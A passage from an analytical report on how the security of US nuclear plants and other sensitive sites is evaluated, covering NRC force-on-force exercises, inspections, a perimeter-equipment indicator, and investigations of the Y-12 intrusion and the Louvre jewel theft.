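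An average can also hide large differences between plants. If one country has 50 plants that would each defeat 90 percent of attacks, and another has 45 plants that would defeat every attack and five that would defeat none, both would report about the same share of effective exercises. But in the second country, an attacker who found out which five plants were weak would always succeed.

Any one plant holds too few exercises to measure reliably how often its guards would win. If they win two out of two, we can be 95 percent confident only that they would win at least 22 percent of the time. After a single win, that figure is 5 percent. Showing a success rate of at least 90 percent with the same confidence would take 29 wins in a row, or about 44 years at two exercises every three years. Exercises are therefore much better at finding particular weaknesses than at measuring a plant's success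 rate.

### Better results than in the 1990s

Guards did much worse in the NRC's earlier program. By 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of the 57 (47 percent), guards failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for tougher reactor security.

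Lyman accepts that plants have improved significantly but estimates that 5 to 10 percent still fail each year. The NRC's numbers are similar. It recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, an average of one a year, which is about 5 percent of inspections at the recent pace of 18 or 19 a year.

The 1990s figure is a share of plants, while the 2025 figures are for exercises, so a fair comparison has to count 2025 results by site. Two exercises were ineffective, so guards lost at no more than 2 of the 18 sites inspected, or 11 percent. This is still a large improvement on 47 percent, and it is more impressive because the NRC has increased the size of the attacking force that plants must be able to defeat.

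But the industry now manages the mock adversary team, which the NRC supplied in the 1990s. Less capable or less determined attackers could account for some of the improvement, and the published results do not show how much.

### How an exercise differs from an attack

The greatest difference between an exercise and a real attack is the warning. The plant learns the date weeks ahead, and the participating guards and alarm operators can expect an attack at any moment. The exercise is therefore a poor test of whether an operator would recognize an intruder among thousands of nuisance alarms. If guards win 90 percent of exercises, but operators on an ordinary night would recognize only 80 percent of intrusions early enough, the plant would defeat about 72 percent of attacks. Plants with good exercise records therefore still need covert tests of the alarm station.

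Another difference is who plays the attackers. NEI manages one of the two teams used at power reactors, and two reactor operators, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. Since 2019 a plant has also been able to propose its own team for NRC approval. The NRC calls the teams independent, and its inspectors and military advisers check that they are well prepared and look for conflicts of interest. These checks should catch a team that openly holds back, but they are less likely to catch one that competently follows its instructions without much imagination.

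Safety rules also distort the simulated fighting. Participants cannot use live ammunition or blow up real doors, so controllers have to decide what would have happened, and they sometimes call a time-out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Letter to Nuclear Energy Institute Inc in Response to a Request* (2025) shows that the guideline on controllers' responsibilities is an NEI document, so the industry also influences their work.

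Some of these distortions can work against the guards. Inspectors who have toured the site and studied its defense plan write the mock attackers' scenarios, which gives them more help than many real attackers would have. A time-out could interrupt a successful defense as easily as a successful attack. Plants therefore have some reason to complain when one simulated event decides the result.

The NRC's staff wants to reduce these disputes. Michael King, the agency's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) that inspectors would stop staging certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and assess them in other ways. The staff would also consider an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many of the attacker's capabilities a single scenario can combine. King argued that this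 would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. But a plant has to be able to defeat the whole design basis threat. If the limit rules out combinations that the design basis threat allows, winning an exercise will no longer show that the plant could handle them.

### When the answers leak

Guards may perform better if they know when a test will take place, and the test can be worthless if they have also seen the questions. The best-known case followed the 2012 break-in at Y-12, when the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the plant's security, partly by testing guards' knowledge. In October 2012 the department's inspector general reported that the questions and answers had circulated among the guard force's captains, lieutenants and officers before the test. An inspector had found a copy in a patrol vehicle.

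The inspector general had made a similar finding at Y-12 in 2004, about a mock attack held there the previous year. Two members of the guard force who were due to take part had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios beforehand, and the inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. Witnesses also described improper practices in the site's performance tests going back to the mid-1980s.

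The leaked test and the leaked scenarios had the same cause. Somebody at a site has to help organize a test, and that person may work alongside the people being tested. A supervisor may pass on material to help colleagues prepare, without intending to cheat. But an evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a guard force was well prepared or had seen the material in advance.

Testers can reduce the damage from a leak by preparing several scenarios and choosing one at the last moment. At Department of Energy sites, assessors similarly select from a catalog of approved scenarios. But the site's own specialists write the catalog, so a leak could reveal every scenario the guards might face. The NRC's staff studied this system when it considered giving reactor operators a larger part in planning. When a plant is more involved, more of its employees know the scenario in advance, so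 controlling who sees it becomes more important.

### Handing the exercises to the plants

Over the years, the NRC has reduced the number of exercises it leads at each plant in a three-year cycle from three to two and, since January 2026, to one. Inspectors also observe one of the exercises that each plant runs for itself every year.

In February 2026 King asked the commissioners to return to two NRC exercises, both in one visit, and to stop observing the plant's own. He explained that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only a narrow kind of attack, and that if the simulation goes wrong, inspectors may have nothing else to judge the plant by. The staff estimated that an inspection with two exercises would take inspectors 144 to 208 hours, and that dropping one would save only about 32 hours. Even so, some in the industry saw the proposal as an increase in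 oversight.

The commissioners rejected the second exercise in April. They told the staff to keep one NRC exercise per inspection for the 2026–2028 cycle, after which the NRC would observe a single exercise conducted by the plant instead of running its own. Carrie Safford, the commission's secretary, recorded the decision in *Staff Requirements* (2026). King's paper had not offered this option.

Two other changes apply before the switch. Plants may now write the detailed scenario, but the NRC still chooses the target sets, the attack's direction and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the finished scenario. The agency will also stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective, and losing one will no longer count as a violation in itself. Plants will still have to correct the weaknesses an exercise exposes.

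The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) gives several reasons for the overhaul: it draws on 25 years of experience, saves resources, and carries out a 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order on reforming the agency. King also wrote that the old labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. Plants that do not fear a violation may be more willing to try difficult attacks and admit what went wrong.

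The industry had asked for even more. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) presents regulatory reform as necessary to meet urgent demand for nuclear energy. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NEI called for an end to NRC-led exercises and a focus on credible threats in the letter it sent with its recommendations that July. Industry representatives also told the agency that dropping pass-or-fail results would make oversight more constructive.

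Critics object mainly that plants will be testing themselves. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and called them a "stage-managed event" that the NRC would only watch. The industry proposed a similar system of self-assessment in the years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's mock attacks at the time, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman writes that the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

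The NRC's own documents partly support this criticism. The agency lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest in its exercises: an independent adversary team, standardized laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that its inspectors write. It uses none of them when it observes an exercise run by a plant. Unless the new program replaces these safeguards, the people with the most to lose from a bad result will choose the scenario, the adversary team and the equipment used to record hits.

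The NRC told Gardner that conflicts of interest are much less of a concern once exercises are used for training rather than graded pass or fail. This is partly right, because managers have less reason to arrange an easy win if losing brings no violation. But a weakness revealed by an exercise may be expensive to correct, so a plant can still save money by not finding it.

Lyman also considers the new arrangement legally dubious. Under the 2005 law, the commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and it must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. But the law doesn't explicitly specify who must run the exercises, and the commission has to reduce conflicts of interest only as far as it finds necessary and appropriate. The NRC could therefore argue that it conducts an evaluation by observing a plant's exercise, though this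 is hard to reconcile with Lyman's account that Congress passed the law to preserve exercises run by the NRC.

Dropping the labels also makes security harder to verify. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but according to King's paper, the annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes. The 2025 count of 30 effective exercises out of 33 may therefore be one of the last such counts, and the public will have no comparable figure to help them notice a decline.

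The decision still stood in September 2026, when Lyman criticized it again. The staff has until June 2028 to explain to the commissioners how the switch will work, including how plants will manage without the adversary teams and laser equipment from NRC-led exercises. Until then, each plant will undergo one exercise led by the NRC and run another that the NRC observes. The agency could use the two exercises to check the critics' main claim. If guards do much better in the exercises that their own employers run, those exercises are probably easier. To compare the results, inspectors would have to score both kinds by the same standard, even though the agency has decided to stop calling either a win or a loss.

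## Inspections, audits and performance indicators

Guards at a US reactor face a mock adversary team only about once a year. Most other evidence about the plant's security comes from inspections, internal audits and performance indicators (figures the plant reports regularly). These methods cover many more ordinary working days than exercises do, but they depend heavily on what the plant records and what inspectors happen to see.

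### What an inspector does

The NRC's resident inspectors work at the plants they oversee. Since July 2026 they have followed the NRC procedure *Security Operations* (2026), under which they observe two or three security activities a year and examine two or three pieces of equipment or guard positions. This takes 16 to 24 hours in total. Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices make longer visits.

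An inspector might read the plant's instructions for searching a truck, patrolling the site or testing a sensor, then watch guards do the task. In the alarm station, the inspector looks for extra duties that could keep the operator from assessing alarms or calling for help. On a tour of the equipment, the inspector checks whether the fence has deteriorated, whether the backup power supply shows a warning and whether the gun ports in guard posts open and close.

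To check compensatory measures, the inspector gets a list of those in force, goes to one of the posts, reads the guard's orders and asks the guard to explain them. A guard posted in place of a broken camera, for example, needs to know which stretch of fence the camera covered. If something seems wrong, the inspector stays at the post and asks for a supervisor.

Inspectors can learn more by following one fault through the records. Suppose an operator reported a dead camera at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, a guard reached the spot at 2:50, a technician replaced the camera on Friday, and somebody tested it the following Monday. The area had no cover for at least 40 minutes. If the guard left on Friday, the plant relied for three days on a camera that nobody had tested. The inspector should also look up the last successful test before Tuesday. If it took place a month earlier, the camera may have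 been dead for weeks.

No single record would show all of this, and the repair order alone would look fine. But a resident inspector's 24 hours cover less than 0.3 percent of the year, and the guards usually know that someone is watching, as they do in an announced test. The procedure advises inspectors to agree with the searching officer on where to stand.

### The NRC's only security indicator

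The NRC once had three security indicators for reactors. It dropped two in 2007 because its inspections already covered the same subjects, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The remaining indicator measures how much of the time perimeter sensors and cameras are out of service.

The formula below comes from a guideline that the NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute produced together and used until the end of 2024, when a revised edition replaced it. The plant adds up the hours over the past year in which guards stood in for broken sensors, and does the same for cameras:

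sensor index = guard hours for sensors ÷ (8,760 × size factor)

camera index = guard hours for cameras ÷ (8,760 × size factor)

indicator = average of the two indexes

A year has 8,760 hours. The sensor size factor is the number of perimeter zones divided by 20, and the camera size factor is the number of cameras divided by 30. Each factor has a minimum of 1.

A result of up to 0.08 is green, the best rating. A higher result is white, which brings more attention from the NRC. The two worse ratings, yellow and red, do not apply to this indicator because the NRC has no risk analysis that links broken perimeter equipment to a need to shut down the reactor. The 0.08 limit is based on the professional judgment of NRC staff.

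A plant with 20 zones and 30 cameras can use about 1,400 guard hours a year, equivalent to one guard posted around the clock for 58 days, before it exceeds the limit. In a conference presentation, Yadav (2026), of Idaho National Laboratory, put the compensatory measures for all kinds of broken security equipment at a single site at roughly 2,000 hours a year or more. If all 2,000 hours counted, the indicator would be 0.11 at the 20-zone plant and 0.06 at one with twice as many zones and cameras.

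The formula leaves out equipment inside the perimeter, such as alarms on the doors to vital areas, and outages caused by extreme weather, planned maintenance and many approved upgrades. If a movable camera replaces a broken one, the indicator does not change, because no guard hours accrue. These exclusions make sense in a measure of how well a plant maintains its equipment, because a plant cannot prevent extreme weather, but less sense in a measure of security, since the sensors are out of service whatever the cause.

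The more serious omission is latent faults. The count starts when a guard takes up the post, so it leaves out the time before anyone discovers the failure. A plant might have 30 cameras that each fail once in two years. If only tests reveal the failures and each repair takes a day, guards will stand in for about 360 hours a year. The indicator will then be 0.02 if the sensors never fail, and it will be about the same whether the plant tests its cameras every week or every six months. But the number of cameras that are dead without anyone knowing is usually zero with weekly tests and about four with tests every six months.

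The NRC says it has kept the indicator because it promotes good practices. The indicator encourages plants to repair equipment quickly but not to look for faults, and a plant that starts testing more thoroughly may get a worse score at first. The agency has also retired the procedure its inspectors used to verify the reported figures every year, and the public can see only whether the result is green.

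### Why findings fell by half in 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and recorded 64 findings, 48 percent fewer than in 2024. A finding usually means that a plant failed to meet a requirement or its own standard and could reasonably have prevented the failure. All but two of the 64 were in the lowest categories of significance. Three came from fuel plants and the other 61 from nuclear power plants:

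| Subject | Procedures completed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 26 | 41 |
| Defense plans and the plants' own exercises | 22 | 6 |
| Access control | 53 | 3 |
| Equipment performance, testing and maintenance | 15 | 1 |
| Security training | 27 | 0 |
| Changes to security plans | 53 | 0 |
| Five other subjects | 89 | 10 |

One inspection often includes several procedures, so these add up to more than 162.

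Inspectors may have found more problems in cybersecurity than in equipment partly because the cybersecurity program is newer, so the counts alone don't show that the plants have weak computer security and excellent alarms. Regular cybersecurity inspections began only in 2022, and inspectors tend to find many problems in a new program. Equipment inspections have gone on for decades, so plants know what to prepare. The single equipment finding is encouraging, but it comes from 15 inspections that each covered a sample of the plant's devices.

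The 48 percent fall in findings from 2024 is also hard to interpret. It implies that inspectors recorded about 123 findings in 2024, 59 more than in 2025. The federal funding lapse from October 1 to November 12 stopped routine inspections and helped reduce their number by 10 percent, from 180 to 162. At the 2024 rate of findings per inspection, 162 inspections would have produced about 111 findings, so the drop in inspections explains only about 12 of the 59 fewer findings.

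The NRC attributes the fall largely to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment inspections. This doesn't explain why findings fell in those areas. The NRC also cites its move toward inspections based on risk and performance. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples that each procedure requires, instead of the higher "nominal" number they had previously aimed for, according to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025).

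The number of findings can fall while security gets worse if inspectors check fewer items. Suppose they check 1,000 items in the first year, one in ten has a fault, and they notice 80 percent of the faults they come across. They record 80 findings. If they check 600 items in the second year and security is unchanged, they record 48, a fall of 40 percent. If the share of faulty items has risen to 15 percent, they record 72, which is still 10 percent fewer than in the first year.

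Older figures have the same problem. *NRC’s 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that the agency made 242 inspections in 2015 and recorded 138 findings, or 0.57 per inspection, compared with 0.40 in 2025. Plants may well have improved over the decade, but the subjects, number of samples and methods of inspection also changed.

Comparisons with later years will be harder still. In March 2026 the commissioners told the staff to revise the criteria for deciding which issues are more than minor (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). If fewer issues meet the new criteria, the number of findings will fall even if inspectors see the same problems. The NRC could make its figures more useful by publishing the number of items checked beside the number of findings, and by checking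 a small random sample in the same way every year.

### Eleven procedures become four

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to replace the NRC's 11 regular security inspection procedures with four. Two new procedures take over the most important parts of eight old ones. Cybersecurity and force-on-force exercises keep their own procedures, and inspectors will check a plant's accounting for nuclear material only when certain conditions call for it. The hours below are King's estimates for one site:

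| Subject | Nominal hours a year, old program | Minimum hours a year, new program |
|---|---|---|
| Force-on-force exercises | 131 | 48–69 |
| Eight procedures merged into two | 116 | 80 |
| Cybersecurity | 35 | 21 |
| Accounting for nuclear material | 5 | As needed |
| Total | 287 | 149–170 |

More than half of the saving comes from force-on-force exercises. Keeping to one exercise per inspection saves roughly another 11 hours a year. However, the table compares nominal hours under the old program with minimum hours under the new one, so the real reduction will be smaller wherever inspectors spend more than the minimum.

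King's staff argued that the new program still covers the same areas of security while concentrating on how well guards and equipment perform. Inspectors can also choose samples based on a plant's recent problems. Resident inspectors, who know the plant and don't have to travel, take over some of the work. The 2025 results partly support this argument, since 80 completed procedures on training and plan changes produced no findings.

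But a lack of findings can also show that inspections work. A plant that expects an inspector to read its training records has good reason to keep them in order, and that reason weakens if the inspector may not come. The staff acknowledged that the new program might miss violations in lower-risk areas and leave some areas without regular inspections. Resident inspectors will also need some training in security, which specialists have handled.

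The change is hardest to justify for cybersecurity, based on the published results. Inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, although cybersecurity accounted for two-thirds of the 2025 findings at power plants. King's paper says that plants now comply better, but that the longer interval could delay the discovery of problems they do not find themselves. In June 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), which audits the agency, counted hundreds of deficiencies in the first two rounds of cybersecurity inspections and said they showed the importance of continued oversight.

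Industry representatives generally supported the consolidation but worried that flexible inspections would be harder to prepare for. That difficulty helps verification, because an inspector who may examine anything learns more about the plant's normal condition than one who follows a familiar list. Lyman objects to the scale of the cuts, which he says bring security oversight back to its level on September 10, 2001. The staff also proposed reducing the NRC's non-security direct inspection hours at reactors by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

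### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

More inspection hours would not necessarily have exposed the guards who were sleeping on duty in 2007 at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut, and slept in a room where they were supposed to be ready to respond to an attack. In March, a former security manager warned the NRC about it in a letter. The agency referred the matter to the plant's owner, Exelon, which investigated and reported that it could not substantiate the claim.

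One of the guards then filmed his colleagues asleep, which the investigation had not documented. In September a New York television station told the NRC about the video. An NRC inspection team confirmed that guards had been inattentive on several occasions, but concluded that this had not significantly degraded the plant's security as a whole. The agency also reviewed how it had handled the letter and changed its procedures for handling such warnings.

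The NRC had resident inspectors at Peach Bottom throughout. But a sleeping guard leaves few traces in the records, because the roster shows a full shift and every sensor works. The security indicator would not change either. To catch guards sleeping, an inspector has to enter the room at the right moment. If guards sleep on one night in ten, an inspector who visits on two random nights has only a 19 percent chance of picking at least one night when they do, and a smaller chance of seeing them asleep if they have time to wake each other.

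The guard with the camera worked beside the others shift after shift, so he did not have this sampling problem. His letter should therefore have counted for more than many routine visits. The NRC asked Exelon to investigate, but confirming the claim would embarrass the company, and it had to get the truth from guards who could lose their jobs. The NRC could have checked the claim independently, with little effort, by visiting that room unannounced at night.

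A regulator can't treat every letter from an insider as proof, because insiders can be wrong and some have grudges, but it can use the letters to decide where and when to inspect. It also needs to protect the writers, because they often risk their jobs and because others who notice problems will see how they were treated.

### Who should do the checking?

The people who know most about a site's weaknesses often have the most to lose by reporting them, as at Peach Bottom.

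| Who checks | Access | Expertise | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and technicians assessing their own work | Every shift and every device | Know the equipment and its usual faults | May hide mistakes or avoid extra work |
| Internal auditors | Wide, if managers support them | Know the organization, but may lack technical skills | Report to the executives who would have to pay for repairs |
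| Regulator | Legal right to enter and see records, but limited time | Can compare many sites | Can penalize a site, but faces pressure over cost and may defend its past approvals |
| Independent inspectors | Depends on their legal powers and the site's cooperation | Strong in auditing, but may have to borrow specialists | Little stake in a good result, but may favor dramatic findings |

Regulators can change some of these incentives. In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that a problem of low to moderate significance will no longer count toward a plant's overall rating if the plant discovers it itself. The NRC expects this to encourage plants to find and fix problems early. Under NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), plants may also volunteer cybersecurity performance measurements and test results for inspectors to review. Both policies use what insiders know, but they work only if someone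 else checks that the plant reports its failures as well as its successes.

The regulator's own incentives need checking too. In response to a 2024 law, the nuclear industry sent the NRC more than 40 recommendations on oversight, and the NRC reported that nearly all of them agreed with feedback from its own staff. They may have agreed because the old program was inefficient, or because people who work together for years can come to share the same blind spots. An inspector general can question both the regulator and the industry. For a similar reason, the US Department of Energy keeps a separate assessment office that reports to the department's leadership rather than to the managers who run the nuclear weapons sites.

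Outside enforcement can matter even when the failure is simple. In October 2024 a British court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs the country's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after a prosecution by the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The company had pleaded guilty to cybersecurity offenses between 2019 and 2023, which included failing to arrange required annual security checks by approved testers. The regulator said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. An inspector needs little technical skill to establish that a required test never took place, so even a basic check of records can be valuable.

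A test that appears in the records is harder to judge. The best approach is usually for the site's own staff to test every device, and for an outsider to repeat a random sample of those tests at short notice. If the staff report 1,000 passes and the outsider repeats 59 of the tests without a failure, the outsider can be 95 percent confident that at least about 95 percent of the 1,000 devices would pass now. The repeat tests should follow quickly, because otherwise technicians could repair a device that was broken when they recorded a pass.

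## What investigations of real break-ins found

A real break-in tests a site's sensors, operators, guards and managers together, without warning. Afterwards, investigators can compare what happened with the ratings the site received beforehand. The 2012 intrusion at Y-12 and the October 2025 theft of crown jewels from the Louvre both have unusually detailed public accounts.

### The night of the Y-12 intrusion

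Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. The fullest public account of the break-in there is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the break-in.

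In the early hours of July 28, three peace activists cut through three fences around the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. They were an 82-year-old nun, a gardener and a house painter. The guard force knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but no guard saw the intruders in person until they had cut all three fences.

The sensors worked, but assessment of the alarms failed in several ways. The fixed camera covering the intruders' point of entry had been out of service for about six months, so an officer inside the building used a movable camera instead. The rules allowed movable cameras to be used for judging alarms only if they were locked in position. The camera showed the intruders getting through the barriers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside through the viewing window.

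The intruders then began hammering on the building's outer wall. Guards heard them but assumed they were maintenance workers, who, the guards later said, often turned up at night without notice. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons plants, questioned this explanation. Plant officials confirmed that some crews worked early in the morning, but said that the guard contractor helped approve such work. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

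The response was also slow and confused. Supervisors sent the first two officers by cell phone, although the site's rules made encrypted radio the main channel. Other guards could have heard a radio call, and the system would have recorded it. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the intruders only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor who arrived later took control.

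The intruders had time at the building's wall that better-equipped attackers might have used. The break-in isn't evidence that the intruders could have stolen uranium, because they never got inside, and Priest, a Washington Post reporter, noted that the uranium was behind 30-foot concrete walls.

In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the Department of Energy's security assessors reported a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but pointed out that the assessors had examined only the alarm system. Good sensors were not enough because operators had no working fixed camera to assess the alarms.

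### Why Y-12's managers did not see it coming

Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed it to delay repairs. The department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, had rated its cameras critical. A senior contractor official at Y-12 told investigators that critical repairs should take five to ten days, but later admitted that this was only a goal. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in, so there had been no great technical obstacle to doing so earlier.

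Other faults were not on the repair list because nobody knew about them. One device had a feature, not identified in the public report, that was not working, and neither security nor maintenance staff knew for how long. Routine tests could not have found this fault, however often they were run, because they checked only whether the device delivered a video feed. The DOE Office of Inspector General judged that the feature would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

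When a camera was broken, the compensatory measure was to send an officer to look. On the night of the break-in, nobody sent one promptly. The measure was also likely to wear officers down, since one nuisance alarm a day would mean about 180 trips that found nothing over six months without a camera. A senior NNSA security official thought that overusing compensatory measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent, which fits the experiments on distrust of alarms.

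Federal officials at the site told investigators that they could not make the contractor repair anything as long as it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. The rule was intended for short gaps but had become a reason not to make repairs. One official said that cost could mean a device was never repaired, which would make its substitute permanent.

Both the contractor and the federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment. Neither analyzed whether the outages together left a whole area poorly protected, although a path calculation using each day's list could have shown this. Guards, who needed the list most, often learned that a device was not working only when they tried to use it to assess an alarm.

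Responsibility was also split between one contractor that ran the cameras and alarms and another that supplied the guards who depended on them. The guard contractor raised many concerns about a new alarm system that Y-12 was installing, and a joint working group considered a number of them significant for security. The project manager, who worked for the other contractor, classed many of these as enhancements to make later.

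### Good ratings from the contractor's own reports

NNSA's headquarters saw little of this. Its quarterly reports on Y-12 relied on the contractor's self-assessments, and senior officials considered the plant one of the best performers in the weapons complex. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) adds that the contractor's monitoring system did not track alarm rates or equipment maintenance until after the break-in, although NNSA had certified the system. Investigators later identified slow repairs and high rates of false and nuisance alarms among the causes.

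Outside checks had meanwhile weakened. From 2010 to 2012 the department scaled back its independent inspections of weapons sites, and federal officials at Y-12 relied more on watching the contractor inspect itself. In March 2012 some of these officials concluded that the contractor's tests of motion sensors outside one building were too lenient to protect the classified material inside. Other federal officials there decided this was not a security vulnerability.

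Two staff members of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012) that the plant had not held a full force-on-force exercise since 2009. They called such exercises the only real way to tell whether a site can protect its material. A full exercise might have exposed the dead camera, but a covert test of a single alarm would have cost less and probably revealed more about the operators.

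Some evaluators had found the problems at Y-12 before the break-in. Priest (2012), in *Security Lapses at Nuclear Complex Identified 2 Years Before Break-In*, revealed that classified government reports in 2010 had described inoperable cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards there. The methods for finding these faults had worked, but the follow-up had failed. An evaluation program therefore has to track whether managers correct the faults it finds. It also has to retest after repairs, because one camera at Y-12 broke down again within days of being fixed.

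### An upgrade that produced more alarms

False and nuisance alarms at Y-12 rose by nearly 25 percent when its new alarm system went into use. The new system was more sensitive than the old one, and Y-12 had kept its old sensors and wiring to save money. The project still met all its baseline requirements and kept to its schedule and budget, at a cost of more than $50 million, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

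Y-12 took steps to reduce these alarms after the break-in, but between May 2012 and July 2014 they made up more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled in an average month. Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made them less efficient.

By October 2011, before the switch began, the people who would use the system had listed almost 200 problems, including cluttered maps and unfamiliar location labels, and considered 36 of them critical. The project manager postponed dealing with the problems until the system was running, and security officials had instructions not to raise them at daily project meetings. NNSA's managers defended such decisions as a trade-off between finishing on time and fixing every problem. The auditors accepted that the two aims can conflict but thought that Y-12 had given up too much performance. Before the old system was removed, a trial period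 with the old sensors connected, in which operators counted alarms and timed their assessments, would have shown how much performance Y-12 was giving up.

The project also drew maintenance workers away from repairs, so the list of broken equipment grew while they installed the new system. A site should therefore test its existing equipment more often than usual during an upgrade.

### After Y-12

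NNSA removed the plant's general manager and the leaders of the guard force, and suspended the guards who had failed to detect the intruders, according to Oak Ridge Today. It also put the guards and the equipment under one contractor and canceled a plan to cut 70 guard jobs. These measures did not immediately change habits at the plant, since copies of a knowledge test circulated among the guards before the follow-up inspection.

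The first officer on the scene, Kirk Garland, lost his job. The inspector general found that he had looked away from the intruders instead of covering his supervisor. Garland did not recall doing so, and the nun said that he had never taken his eyes off them. Either way, he arrived after the dead camera, the missed picture and the silenced alarm had already allowed the intruders time at the wall, and replacing him did not correct those failures.

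NNSA's wider reforms were unsteady. GAO found that the agency had reorganized its headquarters security office twice, and had started and then dropped a program of security inspections. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Diana DeGette described a cycle she had seen several times, in which an incident leads to a strong reaction, time passes quietly, the laboratories complain about paperwork, officials relax the rules, and another incident follows. Years without incidents encourage this cycle because they look the same whether security is good or bad.

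### The Louvre's alarms worked

On October 19, 2025, thieves broke into the Louvre's Apollo Gallery during opening hours and took eight crown jewels worth an estimated €88 million. France's culture ministry ordered an inquiry but kept the full report secret because it describes the museum's security, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l'Igac à la suite du vol* (2025). The investigators later testified under oath before the lower house of parliament, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records their testimony.

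The gallery's window alarm went off within two seconds, and the display case alarms instantly. The staff followed their instructions and moved visitors to safety. The thieves got away with the jewels even though the alarms and the staff's conduct would have scored well in a checklist inspection.

The alarms came too late to be of much use. The window's glass held for only a few seconds, so the attack was well advanced when the first alarm sounded. An outside camera offered the best chance of an earlier warning, but only one of the two near that part of the building was active. Its picture was poor, but it clearly showed the thieves preparing and riding a lift up to the window.

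The central control room had too few screens to show every camera, and nobody brought up this camera's pictures until 9:38, more than two minutes after an operator had called the police at 9:35:33. The camera recorded the theft but did not help detect it. In a path calculation, its detection probability was zero, although it was the only layer at which detection would have left enough time to respond.

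The police then lost time because the operator had not told them where the thieves had entered. Officers headed for the glass pyramid at the main entrance and unknowingly passed the thieves, who were already leaving. Museum staff redirected the police to the riverside. Private guards and the museum's own response staff reached the thieves' equipment in time to save traces of DNA, which later helped identify suspects.

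Noël Corbin, who heads the ministry's inspectorate, testified that another 30 seconds might have let the guards or the police prevent the escape. He named three ways to gain that time: operators could have spotted the thieves before they broke in, the window could have held longer, or the alert could have given the right location. These correspond to better detection, longer delay and a faster response. The 30-second figure is a rough estimate, and the guards would still have had to stop the thieves.

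Much of the public criticism after the theft concerned missing cameras inside the museum. *Après le casse du Louvre, les députés veulent renforcer la sécurité* (Doğansoy, 2026) cites the French audit court's finding that 60 percent of the rooms in the Sully wing and 75 percent of those in the Richelieu wing had none. This serious weakness does not explain the theft, because the Apollo Gallery is in neither wing and the picture that mattered came from a working camera. More cameras would not have helped, because the control room could not display the ones it had.

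### Eight years of warnings

In a 2017 audit, a national security institute warned the Louvre that it could no longer ignore the possibility of an attack with dramatic consequences. In 2018 the jeweler Van Cleef & Arpels assessed the Apollo Gallery and recommended strengthening both the display cases and the window. The museum dealt with the cases but did much less about the window, partly because different departments managed the exhibition spaces and the palace. It also decided not to put back a protective grille. In August 2025, two months before the theft, auditors found that the control room had too few screens for its cameras.

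When the inquiry began, the museum's chief administrator and his deputy did not know about the 2017 and 2018 audits. The inspectors got the 2017 audit from a former president of the museum, who had left in 2021. A week after the theft, the head of surveillance wrote that nobody had imagined such a scenario, although the 2018 audit had illustrated it with a photograph.

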